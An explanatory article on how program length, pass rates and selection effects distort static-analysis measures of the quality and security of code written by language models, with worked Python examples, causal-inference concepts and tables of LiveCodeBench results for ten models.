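# How code length and functional correctness confound measures of code quality in language models

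## What code quality metrics count and how a comparison can mislead

Code quality loosely means what matters about a program besides whether it produces the right output: how easily another programmer can read and change it, how likely it is to break in use, and how well it resists attack. Language models now write a large share of new code, and researchers have run many experiments to measure its quality. One experiment may produce tens of thousands of programs, so researchers can seldom have people read them. Instead, they run automatic tools and count what the tools report. These counts depend partly on quality, but also on how much code the model wrote and whether it works. A researcher who looks only at the counts can therefore mistake a longer program for a worse one, or an unfinished program for a clean one.

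### The typical experiment

A common design is to give several models the same programming tasks and compare the code they write. Huang, Mahmud and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Functional Correctness*, did this with LiveCodeBench, a public collection of competitive-programming problems. They collected the Python answers of 73 models to up to 1,055 problems, 65,663 programs in all, and ran three analysis tools on them. Other experiments use the same models throughout and vary the prompt. Deaconu, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Do Influence Tactics Matter?*, sent five models the same problems under nine openings. One was a plain request for a solution, and the other eight added flattery, an appeal to friendship, a threat or another tactic people use to influence one another at work.

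Either way, both sides of the comparison face identical tasks, so a difference in scores can't come from one side having harder tasks. It must come from the model, the prompt or random variation between runs of the same prompt.

Each program then gets two kinds of score. For correctness, the researcher runs it against the task's tests and counts it as correct only if it passes all of them. The pass rate is the share of solutions that do. Many benchmarks report a related measure, pass@k, which *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) defines as the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task passes. When k is one, this is the pass rate. A program that passes may still be wrong, because tests that check too few cases can miss its errors. For quality, the researcher measures the code's text and structure.

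### One task, two solutions

Suppose the task is to write a function `count_passes` that takes a list of exam scores and returns how many are 50 or higher. One model might answer in two lines.

```python
def count_passes(scores):
    return sum(score >= 50 for score in scores)
```

Another might write this.

```python
def is_pass(score):
    return score >= 50

def count_passes(scores):
    # Add one for every score that reaches the mark.
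    total = 0
    for score in scores:
        if is_pass(score):
            total += 1
    return total
```

The short and long solutions return the same number for any list of scores, so both pass any fair test. How much they differ in length depends on which lines are counted. Total lines, which include blank lines and comments, come to 2 for the short solution and 11 for the long one. Source lines (SLOC), which exclude them, come to 2 and 8.

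A static analyser inspects code without running it and reports where the code breaks the tool's rules. Research in this area often uses Pylint, for Python, and SonarQube, for many languages. A warning is any single finding of such a tool, and the warning count is the number of findings for a piece of code. *Comparing the Quality of Code Generated by Vibe Coding Tools* (2026) describes a SonarQube finding as containing the broken rule, a severity, the line, a message and an estimate of the effort needed for a repair. SonarQube sorts findings into bugs, vulnerabilities and code smells. Sonar, the company behind the tool, defines a smell as a design weakness that makes code harder to modify, such as duplicated code or poor naming. Pylint's *Messages* lists six categories: fatal, error, warning, convention, refactor and information. A warning count in the broad sense includes all six, not just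 the category Pylint calls "warning".

On the two solutions above, Pylint's default rules flag only missing documentation. Rule C0116 (*missing-function-docstring*) flags any function without a docstring, the short text under a function's first line that explains its purpose. Another rule flags a file without one. The short solution breaks each rule once, for 2 warnings, and the long solution gets 3 because it has an extra function. None of these warnings marks a real defect. According to Pylint's documentation, the tool may flag things a programmer did on purpose, and plenty of programmers would leave functions this small undocumented.

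Cyclomatic complexity is the number of linearly independent paths through a piece of code. According to Radon's *Introduction to Code Metrics*, the manual of a tool that both Huang's and Deaconu's teams used, the count starts at 1 and goes up by 1 for each `if`, `elif`, `except`, `with`, `assert`, `and`, `or`, loop and comprehension. An `else` adds nothing, since the decision happened at the `if`. The short solution scores 2, because Radon counts its inline loop like any other loop. In the long solution, `is_pass` scores 1 and `count_passes` scores 3. The long solution is therefore more complex than the short one by sum (4) or maximum (3), but equally complex by mean per function (2).

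The Maintainability Index rolls several measurements into one number, with higher values meant to indicate code that is easier to maintain. With its coefficients multiplied out and rounded, Radon's formula is

$$MI = \max\left[0,\ 100 - 9.47\ln L - 3.04\ln V - 0.13\,G + 29.24\sin\sqrt{2.4\,C}\right]$$

Here *L* stands for the source lines, *G* for the summed cyclomatic complexity, *C* for the percentage of comment lines (converted to radians) and *V* for the Halstead volume, a measure of size built from counts of operators and operands. The index includes length directly, so going from 2 source lines to 8 lowers the long solution's score by about 13 points through the *L* term, whatever the extra lines contain. Its single comment raises the score by about 17 points or more, depending on which line count is used to calculate the percentage. Radon's documentation calls the index "still a very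 experimental metric". Radon gives its top grade to any score above 19, and both solutions score well above that.

Longer programs have more places where a rule can trigger a warning, so researchers often report warning density, the number of warnings per fixed amount of code, usually 100 or 1,000 lines. Huang and colleagues use 100 source lines, while Sonar reports issues per thousand lines of code. Pylint's built-in score also adjusts for length. By default, Pylint divides the number of messages by the number of statements, counting each error five times, then multiplies by ten and subtracts the result from 10.

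| | Short solution | Long solution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total lines | 2 | 11 |
| Source lines | 2 | 8 |
| Cyclomatic complexity, sum | 2 | 4 |
| Cyclomatic complexity, mean per function | 2 | 2 |
| Pylint warnings | 2 | 3 |
| Warnings per 100 source lines | 100 | 37.5 |
| Pylint score | 0 | 6.25 |
| Passes the tests | yes | yes |

The short solution has fewer warnings, but the long one does much better on warning density and Pylint's score, even though the same omission causes every warning in both.

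Neither program touches a file, a network or a password, so a security tool would report nothing for either. A vulnerability finding is a warning about a weakness that an attacker could exploit, such as a database query that a program builds by pasting in whatever the user typed. Bandit, a static analyser for Python, grades the severity of such findings as low, medium or high. Studies often map findings to the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of weakness types, so that results from different tools use the same terms. The vulnerability rate is the share of generated programs with at least one weakness, which differs from the number of vulnerabilities per line. If 10 programs out of 100 contain three weaknesses each, and the 100 programs total 2,000 source lines, the vulnerability rate is 10 per cent and there are 1.5 vulnerabilities per 100 lines.

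### Confounders, mediators and selection

Epidemiologists have precise terms for how comparisons mislead, and these apply to code with little change. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* (Igelström, Craig and colleagues, 2022), a glossary for health researchers, states that confounding can arise when the exposure and the outcome share a common cause that the analysis doesn't control for. Suppose a language model writes a company's small scripts and the staff write its large services. The size of the job is a confounder because it influences both who writes the code and how many warnings the code attracts. The staff's code would then show more warnings even if the staff worked exactly as the model does.

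A mediator is a variable that the exposure changes and that in turn changes the outcome. The part of the total effect that passes through the mediator is the indirect effect, and the rest is the direct effect.

Selection bias arises when cases enter the analysis for reasons related to both the exposure and the outcome. *Simple graphical rules for assessing selection bias* gives the example of estimating the effect of obesity on mortality using only data from people with heart disease, a condition that obesity may cause.

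In a prompt experiment, the exposure is the prompt and the outcome is a measure such as the warning count. The prompt can affect this count through several causal paths. It can change how often the model writes a faulty construct when given the opportunity, which is what people usually mean when they ask whether a prompt improves quality. It can also change the length of the answer, and more lines give the analyser more to flag. Correctness can change too. An unfinished program leaves out branches and error handling that would have drawn warnings, and it is usually shorter, so the paths through correctness and length partly overlap. Task difficulty affects length, correctness and warnings, but it does not affect the prompt, because the experimenter pairs every prompt with every task.

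Length is therefore a mediator in such an experiment. Researchers still speak of "confounding by length", which is imprecise. *Reevaluating the protective effect of smoking on preeclampsia risk* sets out a standard definition, which requires that the exposure does not affect the confounder and that the confounder does not lie on the pathway to the outcome. Length fails both conditions whenever the prompt makes the code longer. It also fails them when a study compares two models on the same tasks and one tends to write more.

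Whether length is labelled a confounder or a mediator matters because the label suggests whether to adjust for it. An analyst who wants to know the effect of an exposure should adjust for a confounder. Adjusting for a mediator changes the question from how many warnings the prompt causes in total to how many it causes apart from those that come with extra length. Someone reviewing the whole program may well care about the total. In *Methods in causal inference. Part 1*, Bulbulia (2024) warns that investigators can spoil a randomised experiment by adjusting for variables that the treatment might affect, or by excluding participants based on something measured after treatment began.

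Research on generated code routinely excludes cases after the fact. In correct-only scoring, the researcher computes quality only over the solutions that passed the tests. Deaconu and colleagues did this for their tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real repairs to open-source projects, reasoning that a patch that fails to apply is hard to compare. They acknowledged that the restriction might bias their estimates. Passing depends on the prompt and on the difficulty of the task, so the programs that pass under one prompt may answer a different mix of tasks from those that pass under another. Because difficulty also influences the warnings, this difference can distort a comparison between prompts. Assigning prompts at random does not prevent the problem. *A counterfactual approach to bias and effect modification* notes that selection bias can occur even when exposure is randomized.

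Two alternatives keep the set of tasks or outputs fixed. The first compares only commonly solved tasks, those for which every model or prompt produced a passing solution. The second uses a joint score, the share of all outputs that are both correct and free of the fault in question. Kadam recommends that studies report quality both over all outputs and over the correct ones, because a program that does almost nothing can look simple and secure.

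### Care by default and care on cue

Many of these experiments are meant to test whether a model writes good code by default or only when something in the context suggests that quality counts. RACE and NoFunEval, as Kadam points out, put the quality requirement into the prompt, so they measure how well a model follows an instruction about quality. CWEval, a security benchmark, keeps hints about security out of its prompts to test what the model does unasked.

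A researcher runs the same tasks with and without a cue. Suppose the model wrote the short solution above when given only the task, and the long one when the task was preceded by the sentence "This code will go into our production system." The researcher would conclude from warning counts that the cue made the code slightly worse, with 3 warnings instead of 2, but from warning density that it made the code much better.

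Care in a language model can only mean something measurable, namely how often the model gets something right when the code gives it the chance. The short solution had two places for a docstring and the long one had three, and both left all of them empty, so the cue did not change the one habit these warnings measure. A human reviewer might still reasonably prefer the long version for its comment and well-named helper function, but Pylint's warning count does not measure either of those qualities.

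Cues in real experiments can directly affect code length. In the LiveCodeBench version of their inspirational opening, Deaconu and colleagues tell the model that "a concise, elegantly structured solution" will guide aspiring developers. If programs came back shorter under that opening, the word "concise" would be enough to explain it, and some drop in warnings could occur simply because there were fewer lines.

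## How warning counts and complexity scores grow with code length

How closely a program's warning count follows its length depends on the rules that produce the warnings. Some rules, such as a limit on line length, can be broken on any line, so each extra line adds another chance of a warning. A rule against unused variables can be broken wherever the program creates a variable.

Other rules barely depend on length. Rules about missing documentation give at most one warning per file or function, so twenty more lines inside `count_passes` in the exam-score example would not have added any of these warnings.

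### The opportunity model

A straight line can represent fixed and length-dependent warnings together:

$$\text{count} = a + b \times \text{lines}$$

In the opportunity model, the constant *a* is the number of warnings a program has regardless of its length, and *b* is the average number of warnings each additional line adds.

Line count is only a proxy for the number of places a warning can occur, such as variables, loops and functions, and this affects what *a* includes. Function-level warnings stay roughly constant and belong to *a* if longer programs have longer functions, but they rise with length and become part of *b* if longer programs have more functions. A repository with hundreds of files of similar size will have a warning count nearly proportional to its length, even under rules that fire only once per file.

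The length elasticity is the percentage change in a count that goes with a one per cent change in code length. Under the opportunity model it is

$$E = \frac{b \times \text{lines}}{a + b \times \text{lines}}$$

which is simply the share of the warnings that comes from the length-dependent part. If *a* is zero, the elasticity is one, and doubling the code doubles the count. If *a* is positive, the numerator is smaller than the denominator and the elasticity is less than one.

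If every program gets 4 fixed warnings (*a*) plus 0.2 per line (*b*), a 10-line program gets 6 warnings and a 20-line program gets 8, so doubling the length adds only a third. Doubling the length from 100 to 200 lines raises the count from 24 to 44, an increase of 83 per cent. The elasticity rises towards one as programs grow because the fixed warnings make up a smaller share of the total. An elasticity estimated from short benchmark answers therefore does not apply to large files.

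### Easy, medium and hard tasks

Huang and colleagues analysed 65,663 programs from LiveCodeBench, which labels each problem easy, medium or hard, so their data show this growth well. They took the first of the ten answers that the benchmark's public archive holds for each model and problem. They ran Pylint 3.3.5, Radon 6.0.1 and SonarQube 10.4 on every program and averaged the results for each model at each difficulty level. They report these averages for ten of the 73 models, the one with the highest pass rate from each of ten organisations.

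Across all outputs, these ten models wrote 2.1 to 4.3 times as many source lines for hard tasks as for easy ones. Average cyclomatic complexity rose by a factor of 1.4 to 3.2, and Pylint warnings by a factor of 1.4 to 3.8. For all ten, warnings grew by a smaller factor than lines did, as the opportunity model predicts when *a* is positive.

OpenAI's o3 at its high reasoning setting makes a convenient worked example. Among its solutions that passed the tests, those for easy tasks averaged 6.41 Pylint warnings and 12.29 source lines. Those for hard tasks averaged 9.71 warnings and 35.90 lines. The slope of the line through these two points is

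$$b = \frac{9.71 - 6.41}{35.90 - 12.29} \approx 0.14$$

and the constant is

$$a = 6.41 - 0.14 \times 12.29 \approx 4.7$$

The calculation did not use medium tasks, so they offer a small check on it. Their passing solutions averaged 21.84 lines of code. At that length, the linear estimate is 7.7 warnings, and the observed average was 7.45.

On these numbers, o3's code has nearly five warnings regardless of length, plus about one more for every seven lines. The elasticity of warnings with respect to length is 0.27 at the length of an easy solution and 0.52 at the length of a hard one. It averages 0.39 over the whole range, calculated by dividing the log of the warning ratio by the log of the line ratio.

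The same calculation for the other nine models gives a positive constant every time, but the constants and slopes differ a lot.

| Language model | Source lines, easy to hard | Pylint warnings, easy to hard | *a* | *b* | Average elasticity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o3 (High) | 12.29 to 35.90 | 6.41 to 9.71 | 4.7 | 0.14 | 0.39 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro-06-05 | 12.64 to 38.72 | 9.25 to 15.96 | 6.0 | 0.26 | 0.49 |
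| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 12.79 to 42.08 | 6.38 to 13.40 | 3.3 | 0.24 | 0.62 |
| Mistral-Large | 11.81 to 32.31 | 5.43 to 10.23 | 2.7 | 0.23 | 0.63 |
| Grok-3-Mini (High) | 11.00 to 45.87 | 4.98 to 12.49 | 2.6 | 0.22 | 0.64 |
| EXAONE-4.0-32B | 13.41 to 43.61 | 6.70 to 14.98 | 3.0 | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| Claude-Opus-4 (Thinking) | 9.91 to 27.28 | 5.70 to 12.36 | 1.9 | 0.38 | 0.76 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 11.36 to 41.05 | 5.19 to 13.87 | 1.9 | 0.29 | 0.77 |
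| Kimi-k1.6-IOI-high | 10.12 to 42.05 | 4.74 to 15.25 | 1.4 | 0.33 | 0.82 |
| OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B | 12.19 to 46.68 | 16.00 to 59.42 | 0.7 | 1.26 | 0.98 |

The straight line is only an approximation. For eight of the ten models, the average for medium tasks lies up to about 10 per cent above the line, so warnings rise a little faster from easy to medium tasks than from medium to hard ones.

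Nearly all of o3's constant comes from findings in Pylint's convention category, which covers style and documentation. This is consistent with warnings that fire once per file or function. The average number of functions in o3's programs rose only from 1.40 on easy tasks to 1.71 on hard ones. If none of these programs had docstrings, the two documentation rules would account for about 2.4 warnings on an easy task and 2.7 on a hard one. Huang and colleagues do not break the counts down by rule, so it isn't clear where the rest of the constant comes from.

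At the other extreme, the warning count of Nvidia's OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B is almost proportional to code length. Most of its findings are in Pylint's "warning" category, with close to one of these per source line at every difficulty level. A rule against the model's indentation style would produce this pattern, since it can fire on line after line. If that is the cause, a single formatting habit accounts for most of the model's warnings.

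The elasticity with respect to code length also depends on the analyser. SonarQube reported an average of 0.69 maintainability issues in o3's passing solutions to easy tasks and 2.12 in those to hard tasks, an elasticity of about 1.05. Pylint's count had an elasticity of 0.39 for the same programs.

None of these slopes is causal, and Huang and colleagues call their results "descriptive associations". Hard tasks need longer programs, but they also need different algorithms and data structures and more special cases. The *b* of 0.14 describes how o3's averages move together as tasks get harder, not how many warnings o3 would add if someone asked it to spread the same solution over more lines. To measure that, an experimenter would have to hold the task fixed and vary only the length.

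On LiveCodeBench, models with higher pass rates tended to write longer and more complex code. The researchers repeated the analysis with 29 of the models on HumanEval, an older set of short Python functions, and found that this tendency was weaker.

### Why cyclomatic complexity follows length

Programmers usually put each `if` or loop on its own line, so a function rarely has many more decisions than lines, and a longer function has room for more decisions. The opportunity model therefore applies to cyclomatic complexity too, where *a* is 1, the score of a function without decisions, and *b* is the number of decisions per line. Complexity is more useful as a separate measure when *b* varies more between functions. If every function had exactly one decision per four lines, its complexity could be calculated from its line count alone.

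Hopkins and Hatton (2019), in *Defect patterns and software metric correlations in a mature ubiquitous system*, found something close to that. They studied the NAG library, a collection of numerical routines in Fortran with 30 years of recorded defects. It had 3,659 subprograms and 266,123 executable lines. Their regression was

$$\text{executable lines} = 3.96 \times \text{cyclomatic complexity}$$

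or about one decision for every four executable lines. The adjusted R² was 0.93. R² is the share of the variation in one quantity that the regression accounts for using the other, so 1 would mean a perfect fit. Hopkins and Hatton called the two measures "almost interchangeable" and compared them to noisy temperature readings in Fahrenheit and Centigrade. Neither was much use for predicting defects. On its own, complexity had an adjusted R² of 0.195 with the number of defects in a subprogram, and executable lines had 0.200.

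The R² of 0.93 looks more impressive than it is, because Hopkins and Hatton forced their line through zero. For a line like this, R, the statistics program they used, calculates R² by comparing the fit with a guess of zero for every subprogram. An ordinary R² compares the fit with a guess of the average, which is a much better guess. The 0.93 is therefore not comparable with R² values from studies that didn't force the line through zero.

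A much larger study came to a different conclusion. Landman, Serebrenik and colleagues (2015), in *Empirical analysis of the relationship between CC and SLOC*, measured 17.6 million Java methods from some 13,000 open-source projects and 6.3 million C functions from the packages of a Linux distribution. The R² between complexity and source lines was 0.40 for Java and 0.44 for C, which the team later corrected to 0.43 in *Corrigendum to: Empirical analysis of the relationship between CC and SLOC* (2017). For Java the fitted line was

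$$\text{complexity} = 0.92 + 0.15 \times \text{source lines}$$

or about one decision every seven lines. Part of the gap between this and the NAG library's one in four comes from the definition of a line, because source lines include declarations and executable lines do not.

Landman and colleagues found that complexity varies more as methods get longer. A Java method of 100 source lines can have a complexity anywhere from 1 to 40, excluding rare exceptions. Half of all the Java methods had three lines or fewer, and complexity can hardly vary in methods that small. The R² between length and complexity fell to 0.30 among methods of at least 20 lines, and to 0.21 among those of at least 77 lines.

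They also fitted a curve in which complexity is proportional to a power of length. The exponent, called the length elasticity, was 0.65 for Java and 0.79 for C. For the passing o3 solutions, average complexity rose from 5.94 on easy tasks to 13.45 on hard ones, an elasticity of 0.76, which is in the same range.

### The dispute over aggregation

Landman and colleagues reviewed 33 earlier papers, most of which reported an R² above 0.5. They suspected that many of the high values came from adding up complexity over whole files or programs. They tested this on their own data by summing complexity and lines for each file, first counting all the lines in the file and then only those inside functions.

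| What the researchers compared | R², Java | R², C |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single methods or functions | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| File totals, all lines in the file | 0.64 | 0.39 |
| File totals, lines inside functions only | 0.73 | 0.70 |

Summing over functions made the correlation between lines and complexity much stronger, even though the code was the same. A file with 50 functions has more lines and more decisions than a file with five, whatever the individual functions are like, so both totals largely reflect the number of functions. In C files, the number of lines outside functions varies so much that the effect appears only when those lines are excluded. Landman and colleagues concluded that summed complexity measures the size of a system more than the complexity of its parts.

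Averaging can have a similar effect. Their review describes a 1984 study by Basili and Perricone, who found no correlation between the length and complexity of individual Fortran modules. When they sorted the modules into five groups by size and compared the group averages, they got an R² of 0.94. Similarly, the three averages in the o3 example above lie close to a straight line, but individual o3 programs may scatter widely around it.

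Aggregation can't explain the result of Hopkins and Hatton, who measured single subprograms, or some of the other high figures in the review, such as an R² of 0.96 for 7,000 Pascal procedures in one commercial system. Each of these data sets comes from a single piece of software. One team working on one kind of problem may well write decisions at a steady rate per line, while thousands of unrelated projects do not. Nobody has shown which case generated code resembles. Code from a single model answering one benchmark could be as uniform as code from a single team, so researchers would do well to check the correlation between complexity and length in their own data before treating complexity as a separate result.

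In *Evaluating the Dependency Between Cyclomatic Complexity and Response For Class*, Stavtsev and Bugayenko (2024) found a correlation of 0.79 (R² = 0.62) between a class's total complexity and its number of methods across 862,517 Java classes. The rank correlation, which gives less weight to extreme classes, was 0.59.

In their data, the median class had three methods but a complexity of only 2. If every method started at 1, the median would be at least 3, so their tool must have counted decisions across the class as a whole. Class complexity can therefore refer to different measures in different studies. The counting rule also affects scores for generated programs. When a model splits its answer into more functions, the total rises if each function starts at 1, but stays the same if the tool counts decisions across the whole program.

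### Length inside the Maintainability Index

With warnings and cyclomatic complexity, length has an indirect effect, through the number of opportunities. The Maintainability Index has it in the formula. Without the comment term and the rescaling to a maximum of 100, Radon's version reads

$$MI = 171 - 5.2\ln V - 0.23\,G - 16.2\ln L$$

with *V* again for the Halstead volume, *G* for complexity and *L* for lines. Because the formula uses the logarithm of length, every doubling costs the same number of points, whether from 10 lines to 20 or from 1,000 to 2,000. On Radon's scale, the *L* term alone takes off 6.6 points per doubling.

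The other two terms also depend on length. According to Radon's documentation, the Halstead volume is

$$V = N \log_2 \eta$$

where *N* is the total number of operators and operands in the code and *η* is the number of distinct ones. More lines mean a larger *N*, and usually some new names as well, so the volume tends to grow slightly faster than length.

The Shape of Code's *Halstead/McCabe* (2025), a post on a software-engineering blog, tested how much the index contains besides length. It used measurements of 730,000 Java methods to predict volume and complexity from lines alone, then put these predictions into the formula in place of the real values:

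$$MI \approx 155.91 - 22.6\ln L - 0.1\,L^{0.71}$$

This length-only version came within 10 per cent of the true index for 99.7 per cent of the methods, and within 5 per cent for 98.6 per cent. Length explains less than half of the variation in complexity between single methods, but it accounts for nearly all of the index because complexity has so little weight in the formula.

The weights in the Maintainability Index have a weak basis. Van Deursen (2014) recounts in *Think Twice Before Using the "Maintainability Index"* that Paul Oman and Jack Hagemeister derived them from a number of Hewlett-Packard systems written in C and Pascal, each between 1,000 and 10,000 lines long. Engineers rated how maintainable each system was, and the two researchers looked for the combination of metrics that best matched the ratings. Tool makers later adopted the weights without recalibrating them, and tools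 now use them to score Python programs of a dozen lines. Van Deursen advises most developers to look at lines of code instead.

In Huang and colleagues' results, the average index for o3's passing solutions falls from 82.12 on easy tasks to 60.50 on hard ones. The *L* term accounts for roughly 10 of those 21.6 points, and volume and complexity also contribute. The drop mostly reflects the longer answers that hard problems need, rather than a decline in the quality of o3's code.

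Comments are the one input to Radon's version of the index that length can't predict. On easy tasks, o3 and DeepSeek-R1-0528 wrote passing solutions of almost the same length (12.29 and 12.79 source lines) and complexity (5.94 and 6.10). But their index scores were 82.12 and 64.93. Of the inputs that Huang and colleagues report, only comments differed much, at 3.59 lines per program for o3 and 0.02 for DeepSeek-R1-0528. When programs are equally long, a difference in this index may therefore reflect little more than whether a model comments its code.

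### What complexity adds once length is known

The Java methods of 100 lines show that complexity can capture differences that line count misses. A method with a complexity of 1 has no branches, and perhaps just sets a hundred fields. A method of the same length with a complexity of 40 needs far more tests to cover its paths.

Cyclomatic complexity misses some structure that matters to a reader. Three `if` statements score 4 whether they are in a row or nested, yet a programmer reading the innermost line of the nested version has to keep three conditions in mind. SonarSource (now Sonar) introduced Cognitive Complexity in 2017 partly to capture this. *Demystifying and Assessing Code Understandability in Java Decompilation* (2024) gives an example where a loop adds 1 to the score and an `if` inside the loop adds 2, one for itself and one for the nesting. By that rule, the three `if` statements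 score 3 in a row and 6 when nested. The two versions can have the same number of lines, so the difference does not come from length.

SonarSource first supported its Cognitive Complexity score with evidence that developers fixed code the tool had flagged. *An Empirical Validation of Cognitive Complexity as a Measure of Source Code* (2020) rejected this evidence as insufficient because it did not test whether the score reflects how hard code is to understand, so the paper tested this. According to *Demystifying and Assessing Code Understandability in Java Decompilation*, higher scores correlated with longer comprehension times and with developers' own ratings of how understandable the code was.

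But longer code also takes longer to read, so a correlation with reading time can't by itself separate the effect of nesting from that of length. Chowdhury, Holmes and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Debate*, found this problem in an experiment by Johnson and colleagues, in which developers read code faster when it followed rules such as limiting nesting. The published snippets that broke the rules were much longer than those that followed them, so length alone might explain the difference in reading time.

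A fair test of a complexity metric is whether it improves a prediction that already uses length. Chowdhury and colleagues ran this test on the histories of 733,577 Java methods from 47 projects. They first used length to predict how much developers would later change each method, and then found that adding a complexity metric to the regression improved the prediction. Nesting depth was more useful for small methods than for large ones, because it soon reaches a ceiling and then hardly varies. Cyclomatic complexity has no such ceiling and did not become less useful in long methods.

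In *Rethinking Complexity Metrics for LLM-Integrated Applications*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 118 components of applications that call a language model as they run. They used the commit history to measure how much maintenance each component had needed. With code size held fixed, the correlation between cyclomatic complexity and maintenance was 0.06, which was not statistically significant. Only 10 of the 52 metrics they tried stayed significant. The strongest correlations were for counts of distinct things that a component has to manage, such as the places where it calls the language model (0.38) or the attributes in which it stores memory (0.40).

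The two results conflict less than they appear to. Chowdhury and colleagues measured single methods, while a component in the data of Xu and colleagues is typically a whole class, and one is 439 lines long. Complexity summed over a whole class is close to a measure of size, so little correlation should remain once size is held constant. The sample of 118 components is also small enough that the margin of error on a correlation of 0.06 is about 0.18 either way, so a modest effect is still possible.

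Experiments on AI coding tools face the same limit on a smaller scale. *In-IDE Code Generation from Natural Language* (2021) compared Python that programmers wrote with and without a plugin that generated code from descriptions. Code written with the plugin was about four source lines longer on average, but its cyclomatic complexity did not differ significantly. The extra lines may still have contained extra decisions. At the rate Landman and colleagues found for Java, four lines would add only about 0.6 decisions, and an experiment needs many programs to detect a change that small.

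## How vulnerability rates depend on the amount and kind of code

Security studies often report the vulnerability rate, which is the share of programs with at least one weakness. This rate rises with program length even if the chance of a weakness in each line stays the same, because a longer program has more lines where a weakness could occur. Counting each vulnerable program only once, however many weaknesses it has, doesn't remove this effect.

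### The chance of at least one flaw

Suppose each line has a small probability *p* of containing a flaw, independently of the other lines. The chance that all *n* lines are free of flaws is then (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times, so

$$P(\text{at least one flaw}) = 1 - (1 - p)^n$$

If each line independently has a 0.2 per cent chance of containing a flaw, a 50-line program has a 9.5 per cent chance of at least one flaw, and a 150-line program has a 26 per cent chance. In a study, a model that writes 150-line programs would therefore show nearly three times the vulnerability rate of one that writes 50-line programs, even though both average two flaws per thousand lines.

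The share of programs with at least one flaw is almost proportional to program length while that share is low. It flattens as it nears 100 per cent, because additional flaws increasingly occur in programs that already have one. The share is 63 per cent at 500 lines and 86 per cent at 1,000 lines.

Real flaws are not independent, because a model that builds one database query unsafely will probably build the next one the same way. In *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code*, Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori (2025) ran the static analyser Semgrep on functions written by people and by three language models. Their data show this clustering. One of the models, Qwen2.5-Coder, averaged 0.12 security findings per Python function. If those findings had been independent, about 11 per cent of its functions would have had at least one. Only 5.7 per cent did, and those averaged 2.1 findings each. Some of the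 clustering may come from long functions or from several rules firing on the same line.

Human programmers had nearly the same vulnerability rate on those tasks, 5.6 per cent, but Qwen2.5-Coder's functions had a third more findings in total, which the vulnerability rate does not reflect.

Independence also fails because programs differ in what they do. If four out of five tasks involve nothing an attacker could exploit, the vulnerability rate can't go above 20 per cent, however long the programs get.

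### Confirmed vulnerabilities in cryptographic libraries

Static analysers raise false alarms, so confirmed vulnerabilities are a better test of whether the number of flaws depends on code size. *You Really Shouldn't Roll Your Own Crypto* (Blessing, Specter and Weitzner, 2021) studied eight open-source encryption libraries, using vulnerabilities from the CVE list, a public catalogue of known security flaws in released software.

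They compared the vulnerabilities introduced in each of four major versions of OpenSSL, the most widely used of these libraries, with the net lines of code each version added. Together the four versions added 79,686 lines and 98 known vulnerabilities, or about 1.2 vulnerabilities per thousand lines. The true rate is probably higher, since some flaws remain undiscovered.

Blessing and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.8 between lines added and vulnerabilities introduced, but the correlation calculated from their table is 0.4. With only four versions, neither value is distinguishable from chance, so neither establishes that larger versions introduced more vulnerabilities.

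Their second comparison is more informative. In 2014, researchers disclosed Heartbleed, an OpenSSL flaw that let attackers read servers' private memory. Two teams then copied OpenSSL's code and cut it down, producing LibreSSL and Google's BoringSSL. The code they copied contained 59 vulnerabilities that were discovered later. Blessing and colleagues counted how many of these each team had removed. The LibreSSL team removed 22 per cent of the code and 25 per cent of the vulnerabilities. The BoringSSL team removed 70 per cent of the code but only 41 per cent of the vulnerabilities.

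Less code therefore meant fewer flaws, but not in proportion. BoringSSL kept 30 per cent of the code and 59 per cent of the flaws, so it had about twice as many of these flaws per line as OpenSSL. Someone who looked only at vulnerabilities per line would conclude that the cuts had made the library worse. Much of the code Google removed was for outdated ciphers and protocols, which fewer people use, so perhaps fewer had looked for flaws in it.

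Vulnerability rates also depend on the kind of software. From about 2010 to 2015, OpenSSL gained 1.19 known vulnerabilities per thousand added lines, while Mozilla's cryptographic library NSS gained 0.45, Ubuntu Linux 0.40 and the network analyser Wireshark 0.29. All four are written mainly in C or C++, so the programming language doesn't explain the gap. Differences in reporting might explain some of it. The CVE list had only one entry for BoringSSL, Google's fork of OpenSSL, from 2010 to 2020, although 35 of the 59 OpenSSL flaws affected it.

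Memory errors made up 37 per cent of the vulnerabilities in the cryptographic libraries. In C, any line that handles an array or a pointer can contain such an error, which makes line count an acceptable measure of exposure. Python and Java manage memory automatically, so security flaws in those languages tend to arise from more specific operations.

### Lines and opportunities

Most lines in a Python or Java program can't contain a security flaw. A flaw can arise only where the program does something an attacker can exploit, such as opening a file, querying a database or deserialising data (turning stored data back into objects).

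Sabra, Schmitt and Tyler (2025), in *Assessing the Quality and Security of AI-Generated Code*, a study from Sonar, sorted the vulnerabilities in five models' Java code by type. Four categories accounted for 80 to 93 per cent of each model's total:

- file paths, commands or queries that an attacker can manipulate
- passwords written into the code
- weak cryptographic settings
- XML parsers that an attacker can trick into reading other files

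A program that does none of these things can run to any length without adding to those categories.

Competitive-programming code comes close to that. These programs read input, compute an answer and print it. For the ten LiveCodeBench models in the previous section, Huang and colleagues report an average of 0.00 security findings per program at every difficulty level, even though hard tasks took several times as many lines as easy ones. They attribute this to the tasks having little to do with security. The zeros are unlikely to be due to rounding, because at the densities Sonar found in Java, a 45-line program would average about 0.02 findings, enough to show in the reported averages. This comparison is rough, since the programming language and the edition of SonarQube differ.

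The per-opportunity rate is a better measure of care. It is the share of security-relevant operations that a model handles unsafely. If this rate is *q* and a program contains *k* such operations, the chance of at least one flaw is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*, again assuming flaws occur independently. The programs below come from a hypothetical model that handles one file operation in ten unsafely.

| Program | Lines | File operations | Chance of at least one flaw | Expected flaws per 1,000 lines |
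| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short | 20 | 1 | 10% | 5 |
| Long, with the same operation | 60 | 1 | 10% | 1.7 |
| Long, with more operations | 60 | 3 | 27% | 5 |

Suppose a language model writes three programs with equal care: a short one, the same program padded with harmless lines, and the short program with two more file operations. Each of the usual measures still differs across the programs. The padding cuts flaws per line by two-thirds, and the extra file operations nearly triple the vulnerability rate.

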